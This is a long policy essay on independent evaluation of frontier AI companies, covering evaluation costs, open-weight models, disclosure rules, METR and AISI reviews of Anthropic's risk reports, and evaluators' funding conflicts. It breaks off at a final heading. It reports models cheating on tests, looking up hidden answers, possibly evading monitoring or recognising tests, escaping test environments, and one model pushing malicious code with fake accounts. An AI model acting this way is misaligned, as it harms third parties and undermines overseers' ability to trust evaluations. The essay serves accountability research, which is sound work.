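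If three experts attempt a 270-hour task at an assumed $100 an hour, the human comparison costs $81,000. Twenty such tasks would cost about $1.6 million, and they might not stay useful for long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, models would catch up with tasks eight times as long as their current horizon in less than a year and a half.

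METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity may delay results or force it to skip a model. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers because capacity is limited. It says that adequate tests don't exist yet, so the country needs a larger sector of outside organisations that can attract the money and talent to develop them.

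Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra also considers the science of whether humans could lose control of AI too young for neat audits. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate specific questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. On this account, more independent researchers are needed because the science is weak.

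Deeper access would also help answer some of the questions the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation left open. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly obvious, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch something worse. But if a later model appears to behave much better, it may only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

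The sceptics' argument is also weaker where a single result is enough to answer the question, as the British institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was. The limits of the science matter more when evaluators try to show that a model is safe or measure exactly how capable it is.

### How far open-weight models can substitute

Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study an open-weight model. If such a model is close enough to the frontier, researchers may be able to answer most scientific questions without help from OpenAI or Anthropic.

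The gap between open-weight and closed models is small by one measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a broad index of capabilities. The overall leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

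Other measures give a longer lag. Mozilla estimates from METR's time horizons that open models lag by about 4.4 months, and that closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can at the same date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

Slow research makes the effective delay longer. Suppose a team starts work on the best open-weight model when that model is three months behind public closed models, and takes four months to finish. Its results will then describe abilities that a public closed model had seven months earlier. If the team first spends nearly four months getting public computing time, the delay is about 11 months.

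All these estimates also compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that uses a model internally for two months before release is in effect two months further ahead than the estimates suggest.

A delay of this length is tolerable for many purposes. Researchers can use open-weight models to study why models cheat, how well retraining removes safeguards, or whether a model's activations show that it has recognised a test. They can also study what a criminal could do with a model that nobody can recall or switch off. Policymakers need to know this whether or not closed models are more capable, and open models are the right ones to test for it.

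Open weights don't reveal everything about how a model was made. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher who finds a strange behaviour may therefore be unable to trace it to its source.

The larger limitation of open-weight research is that it can't answer some questions about specific companies. A study of Kimi can't establish whether OpenAI's filters work, how many of Anthropic's internal agents its monitoring covers, or what Google's unreleased models can do. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says outsiders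 had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what happened. Open-weight research might explain why a model would do this, but it couldn't have revealed that these incidents had occurred.

Open-weight models reduce the need for access in basic research and in research on some dangerous capabilities. They are much less useful for judging a particular company's safeguards, staff or unreleased models, which are central to the new frontier laws.

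### When disclosure could replace outside research

The companies found some of the same incidents themselves because they had the systems, the logs and the staff who understood both. If developers know their models best, paying outsiders to repeat their tests may be a poor use of money, and a law requiring fuller disclosure could produce more evidence at a lower cost.

Developers have reasons to look for faults in their own models. Customers won't keep paying for a coding agent that cheats on its tasks or deletes their files. A serious accident could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a ban. Disclosure rules can also cover every large developer, while a group like METR has to choose which models to test.

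Better disclosure would also help the companies themselves. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle problems such as monitoring, but that the documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share this information privately, so publication is their main way of learning from one another.

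Disclosure could replace most outside research only if, among other things, companies looked for faults themselves. A company that isn't monitoring its agents may have nothing to disclose. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal systems.

The developer would also have to benefit from finding the fault. That is likely when the fault annoys customers, but less likely when it mainly hurts other people, as a model's help with a cyberattack would. Fear of liability also gives managers a reason not to ask certain questions. Legal protection for prompt reporting, combined with heavy penalties for concealment, could change this.

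The rules would have to require companies to report specific facts. An official learns very little from "We monitor internal use extensively," and could do more with a statement that monitoring covered 90% of internal agent sessions in a given quarter and that staff reviewed 1,000 alerts and confirmed seven incidents. Cotra notes that no company's public claims currently cover all the important questions about loss of control. Even detailed test scores may mislead, because training could have improved a model's scores on safety benchmarks without making it safer.

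Finally, companies would have to act on what they learn, and somebody would have to notice if they left something out. The evidence on the first point is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* identified 179 findings by outside evaluators that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company made no specific and proportionate public response. Stephen Casper, a co-author, has long argued for deeper outside access. The study also counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but officials can't rely on fixes they can't see.

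Catching an omission requires outsiders who can inspect a company's records and test its models. Disclosure rules can make their work much more efficient by letting them check a sample of the company's claims instead of repeating all its tests, but the rules can't replace them. For questions that can be answered only from a company's logs, improving disclosure rules is probably a better investment than adding academic computing power, provided that an inspector can check the logs.

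### AI agents as research labour

The shortage of people who can do such inspections may be hard to fix by hiring. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. AI agents could help a small organisation fill the gaps, for instance by writing test software, running experiments repeatedly or searching thousands of transcripts for signs of deception.

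Agents are most useful where their work can be checked automatically. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

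This is probably because developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research question, because success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. For now, agents can probably relieve a shortage of programmers more than a shortage of experienced evaluators, though that could change quickly.

The companies get the same help first. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies also run their AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is a rough impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible that the companies use more. An evaluator with a public model and a small budget can't match a company that runs thousands of copies of a better model.

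Agents will narrow the gap between outside evaluators and AI companies only if they speed up the evaluators more. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, an outside group that also doubled its output would only keep up. If the group's output rose by half, it would be more productive but still fall further behind, because it could do 25% less testing for the same amount of AI progress.

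Outside researchers would do better if companies gave them the internal agents that company staff use, with enough computing power to run them. METR's team at Anthropic already has access to some internal AI tools. But using a company's model to investigate that company would make evaluators dependent on it in a new way. They would also have to check the model's work carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up hidden answers during its own tests, and an agent that does this might take similar shortcuts when it helps to test another model. Evaluators could repeat important parts of the analysis with an open-weight agent from a different developer, though it may be a few months behind.

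## Do outsiders find what companies miss or leave out?

People who want more outside testing expect it to reveal faults that companies overlook or keep quiet about, while those who would rely on disclosure expect the companies' accounts to be reasonably accurate. The best evidence comes from cases where a company and an outsider judged the same model or claim. In the published cases, outsiders have seldom rejected a company's overall verdict on how dangerous its models are. They have more often found that a high score depended on unusual test conditions, that the evidence for a verdict was weak, or that the company's account left something out.

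### Scores that depend on test conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose development it had paid for. Epoch AI, which runs the test, evaluated the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

OpenAI's headline figure may well have been correct for the version it tested, but customers got a different version, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI made the figure up. Epoch AI suggested that the company might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

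A company can also get a flattering score by testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It found that the site let some companies test unreleased variants privately and reveal only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

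If all 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score about 10 points up or down, the highest-scoring one will land about 20 points above its true level on average, even though nobody has falsified anything. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies concerned, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Competitors have also checked each other by agreement. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models, run with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one factual test, which reduced their errors but also their usefulness. Both companies reported good results about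 their rival as well as bad ones. But each ran its own tests and didn't try to check particular claims in the other's system cards, so the results don't measure how often those claims were wrong.

### The same verdict on weaker grounds

Risk reports are harder to check than scores because they end in a judgement. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR accepted Anthropic's judgement of the level of risk in at least four of them.

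The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), largely confirmed Anthropic's conclusion. The evaluators had seen unredacted drafts and agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. Later reviews were more critical of the reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that its reasoning was weak in places. METR also doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough.

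Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research had a weaker basis. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the staff survey behind it covered only 16 people, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no", which changes the result by about six percentage points. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

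The most important disagreement about reasons came in October. In August, Anthropic had given a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The February rating had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

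In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) offered their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

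An official who hears only that METR agreed could therefore draw the wrong lesson. A model that is safe because it was trained well may have a successor that is safe for the same reason, but if the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the argument weakens with each improvement.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it told METR. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without testing a model. Anthropic had itself listed some weaknesses, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

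METR's November review of the section on automated research found a narrower gap between the public report and the private estimate. The report said Anthropic had "not yet" reached a twofold speedup, while the private central estimate was just below two (METR calculated 1.97, Brinsa reports). The two were consistent, but someone who read only the public report could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.3, well short of the early warning threshold that METR thought the models might already have crossed.

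### Missing and disputed incidents

Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR.

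Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The company found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without METR's review.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another incident itself. In July, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs (21%). The ordinary cyber safeguards were off, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often customers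 would see such behaviour.

Both organisations investigated and published their findings on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

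This matters because a company may prefer to blame the test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later retreated from this claim. AISI investigated a different incident, but its findings suggest that a faulty set-up is at best a partial explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation.

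According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Improved training would mean the problem is shrinking, whereas models that recognised the test may behave just as badly in real use. Suppressing the internal patterns associated with test awareness, as Anthropic has done with some earlier models, would help show which explanation is right, but an outside team would need access to the model's internals.

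### When outsiders are wrong

Outsiders make mistakes too. Before METR looked into research at Anthropic, its team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. METR later estimated a factor of about two, which was closer to the company's figure than to Greenblatt's.

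Outsiders' tests can also mislead. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR used for its time-horizon benchmark, have public solutions. Models have probably seen many of these solutions in training, which could make them look more capable than they are. It is unclear how many of the 64 tasks with public solutions were among the 97 that METR used. METR acknowledges the 34% figure and also disclosed that its usual test had failed to give a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

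Outside evaluators may catch a company's mistakes, but they can also create new dangers. AISI was partly responsible for the Mythos 5 incident because it had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice until it later stopped doing so. The four incidents Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

### The cases compared

The table also includes AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the clearest case of an outsider finding a safeguard failure that the developer had apparently missed. It leaves out the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't test particular claims.

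| Company claim | Outside finding | Access needed | Size of difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath (OpenAI, 2024) | About 10% for the released model | Customer account, plus the private problems | About 15 percentage points | Different version, settings or problems |
| Llama 4's high leaderboard rank (Meta, 2025) | Meta had privately tested 27 variants | Leaderboard data | Unknown | Publishing the best of many results |
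| Safeguards block dangerous cyber requests to GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | Universal jailbreak after six hours | Pre-release model and expert testers | Safeguards failed against one method | Company testing missed the method |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low (Anthropic, 2025) | METR agreed | Unredacted drafts | Little or none | None needed |
| Risk from automated research is very low (Anthropic, February 2026) | METR agreed, but relied on other evidence | Non-public material | None on the verdict; large on the evidence | Small survey and a miscounted answer |
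| Misalignment risk is low (Anthropic, August 2026) | Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Internal version of the report | None on the verdict; large on confidence | Weak methods; examples left out of the public version |
| AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two (Anthropic, August 2026) | "Roughly two" would be more informative | Private report and internal data | 1.97 against "not yet" 2 | Wording that hid the uncertainty |
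| Three unauthorised intrusions (Anthropic, July 2026) | A fourth, which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR | Internal transcripts | One incident | Incomplete search |
| Mythos 5 is the most aggressive model tested (Anthropic, October 2026) | AISI agreed, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better | Model with cyber safeguards off | None on the behaviour | Training and test awareness are hard to separate |

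The miscounted survey answer is the only plainly false figure among these cases. Most of the other differences come from what a company chose to test, how thoroughly it looked and how it worded the result. Outsiders could question the mathematics score and the leaderboard rank without a company's internal records, but they needed private material to judge Anthropic's risk reports.

### Why the published cases mislead

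These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often company claims are wrong. All five METR reviews concern Anthropic, which has been unusually willing to share drafts. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, of which METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The record contains much less about American developers that refuse to cooperate.

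Disagreements also attract more attention than agreements. Suppose outsiders check 100 claims and find 10 wrong. If nine of the 10 disagreements become public, but only 18 of the 90 agreements do, a third of the public results will be disagreements, and the companies will look more than three times as unreliable as they are.

Contracts can bias the record in the opposite direction. If 10 of 100 results disagree with companies, and companies block half of those disagreements but none of the agreements, the public will see five disagreements among 95 results, or about 5%. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it redacted nothing. If a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that the review had existed. In its acceleration assessment, METR could disclose that material had been redacted, but readers can't tell which of the company's claims the missing evidence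 supported.

Some disagreements disappear because the company fixes the problem before publication. This is good for safety, but it makes outside review look less useful than it was. METR dealt with this well in May, when it published its original review of Anthropic's February report alongside an updated one reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and told readers to rely on the original.

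Companies also report faults that no outsider is known to have found. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons hadn't run on 133 million contractor chats. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Counting only cases that outsiders also judged leaves out disclosures like this, and so understates what companies find.

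### A test that could settle the question

A better study would check a random sample of company claims and publish every result. Researchers would list all the checkable claims in the system cards and risk reports that large developers published in a given year, sort them by type, such as test scores, safeguards and monitoring, and sample from each type. They would draw the sample after the companies had published these documents, so that companies couldn't prepare the chosen claims more carefully than the rest. Companies would have to keep the exact model versions and settings available.

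Two outside teams would then test each claim without seeing each other's results. Before starting, they would register their methods and say how large a difference would count as a disagreement. Each team would repeat the company's test as exactly as possible to check whether the company had reported its result correctly, then run a test of its own design to check whether the result supported the broader claim. For example, the teams might reproduce OpenAI's FrontierMath score but find that it didn't accurately describe the model OpenAI sold.

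The second team is necessary because evaluators also disagree with each other. If the two teams' scores usually differ by 10 points, a 10-point gap between a company's score and one team's is weak evidence about the company.

If 20 of 100 claims failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 13% to 29%. Assuming the two teams together spend $50,000 per claim, the study would cost $5 million, between a third and a half of CAISI's annual budget. For tests of weapons knowledge, the teams could publish only whether their results matched.

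The direction of the errors would help show their cause. A company gains from high scores on ordinary benchmarks and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. If it reported higher scores than outsiders did on the benchmarks and lower scores on the dangerous-ability tests, that would suggest a bias in its own favour. If its scores were higher on both, it might just be better at drawing out its model's abilities.

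Duplicate tests work less well for judgements such as "the risk is low". For these, the two teams could receive the same private evidence and separately estimate the risk before reading the company's conclusion. This would show whether different people reach the same answer from the same evidence, though they could all be wrong.

Checking a sample of a company's claims also can't reveal something the company never mentioned, and randomly sampling its logs would rarely help. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had occupied a single transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Testing the company's own search for incidents would be more useful. Outsiders could plant 50 realistic fake incidents in a copy of the logs, without telling the staff who run the search, and count how many the staff find.

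## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies that admit and fund them?

Testers would need a company's permission to check a random sample of its claims or plant fake incidents in its logs. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence several times and still has access, which is encouraging. But an evaluator that expects to need a company's permission next year has a reason to hold back criticism this year, whoever pays its staff. Critics also point out that some evaluators take fees from AI companies and others rely on donors who have invested in those companies.

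### Who pays for outside evaluation

METR is funded mostly by donations. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026: assessing risk across the industry, measuring what models can do, and studying how well automated monitoring works. The $15 million total is about as much as the US government's CAISI has this year.

METR's first large gift, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

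METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all gifts from AI company employees. Barnes also wrote that money matters so much to METR because it competes for staff with the companies it assesses, where pay is rising fast.

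Donors could also pay for most of the model use that the companies give METR for free. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, a tenth of what METR sought for 2026. But donors couldn't buy access to unreleased models, because no company sells it.

Apollo Research started with philanthropic money, including about $1.5 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher, and would have a new conflict of interest if an AI company it was evaluating became a major customer. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

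AVERI, the auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, according to *Fortune*. Some of that money came from current and former employees of frontier companies, a source of funding that METR's present rules would forbid.

These sums are small compared with what one company plans to spend.

| Organisation or fund | Amount |
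|---|---|
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by its launch |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and philanthropists) | More than $10 million pledged in 2023 |
| CAISI | $10–15 million a year |
| METR | About $15 million sought for three workstreams in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80–90 million a year |
| Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation | At least $200 million a year on average |

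The last figure is a fifth of the $1 billion Anthropic expects to invest over five years. A tenth of it would more than cover METR's three workstreams.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment.

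The evaluation fee is probably a smaller threat to Accenture's independence than its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Because Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt the product it has agreed to evaluate, a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales.

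The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions let companies pay embedded evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture's fee may well meet that condition, but the business group is hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant business with the company.

Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business. METR has less to fall back on if companies deny it access. But the people who run Accenture's Claude practice depend on Anthropic's business much more than the firm as a whole does.

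Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Claude and building a business on it.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

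The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that philanthropy doesn't solve the problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would regard an environmental inspector whose charitable funders owned shares in BP and Shell.

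Anthropic's announcements confirm some of these links. In May 2021, it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received money on the fund's recommendation. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR supporter. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money behind Coefficient Giving, which helped start Apollo. Jane Street invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and some of its people donate to METR.

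The announcements show who invested, but not who still holds shares or how many. *Forbes* reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so they no longer stand to profit from it themselves. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well, so an evaluator who hopes for a grant from that charity has a slight interest in Anthropic's success.

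This kind of influence is much weaker than that of a salary. METR has many donors, and nothing suggests that they sign off on its findings. Donors also don't necessarily want findings that are friendly to the companies. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in developing the most powerful models and gives the companies poor safety grades. Still, the test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Some reasonable people would, so evaluators should list their donors' known stakes in each report and let readers judge.

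### Job offers and former colleagues

The Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so one of the organisations the standard is meant to constrain had a large part in setting it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the standard.

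AEF-1 asks whether evaluators simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one of the people who worked on METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic had been discussing a job there. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the talks, which the checklist didn't require.

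Other ties were easier to miss. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on an assessment that covered OpenAI. METR had announced his OpenAI background when it hired him, but the assessment's checklist didn't mention it.

Having evaluators' new hires wait before assessing a former employer would be more practical than refusing to hire from the companies, because people who have worked there understand the systems best. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its rules for embedded assessments. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company later is a harder case, because the two may not have discussed a job yet.

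Bak-Coleman also raises the case of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the assignment. This conflict works in the opposite direction, because a part-owner of Goodfire would benefit if OpenAI looked bad. American heart-disease guidelines handle such conflicts sensibly by letting a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

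The evaluators also have ties to each other. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and several groups share donors. These ties reduce the benefit of admitting several evaluators at once, because people with similar careers and funders may overlook the same things.

### What METR left out

The best evidence that access affects what evaluators publish comes from METR itself. In the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this dependence had influenced the study's design and smaller decisions.

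METR let any company leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers would not have learned about a company that joined and then left. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

In some cases the evaluator left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. Good researchers routinely leave out weak claims, but doing so biases a report if the evaluator holds criticism to a higher standard than praise. Suppose a draft contains five weakly supported claims favourable to the company and five unfavourable ones. If the evaluator cuts four of the unfavourable claims and one of the favourable ones, the final report is more flattering than the draft, even if every remaining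 sentence is true.

METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also deserves credit for describing the pressure it faced, since other evaluators probably face it too. But METR takes no money from these companies, so replacing company fees with donations or public money wouldn't remove this pressure.

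### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

It is usually hard to prove that a conflict of interest changed an auditor's findings, because nobody has taken a second measurement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged second measurements in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

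Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, with many readings just below the limit. When independent teams repeated the measurements, they found that 59% exceeded it.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, and the others continued as before. The new system had four parts:

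1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't reward a good report or punish a bad one.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. Auditors knew that this could happen to any of their reports.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

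Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial didn't measure how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

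### Company-funded drug studies

Bak-Coleman also cites medical research, where sponsorship has a subtler effect. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers to compare drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The interval for side effects, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show a difference.

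The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at hiding from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Sponsors can also influence a study in ways that a quality checklist may miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the review can't prove that funding caused the difference. Manufacturers may mainly fund studies of products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even if the studies were unbiased.

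### How far these findings apply to AI

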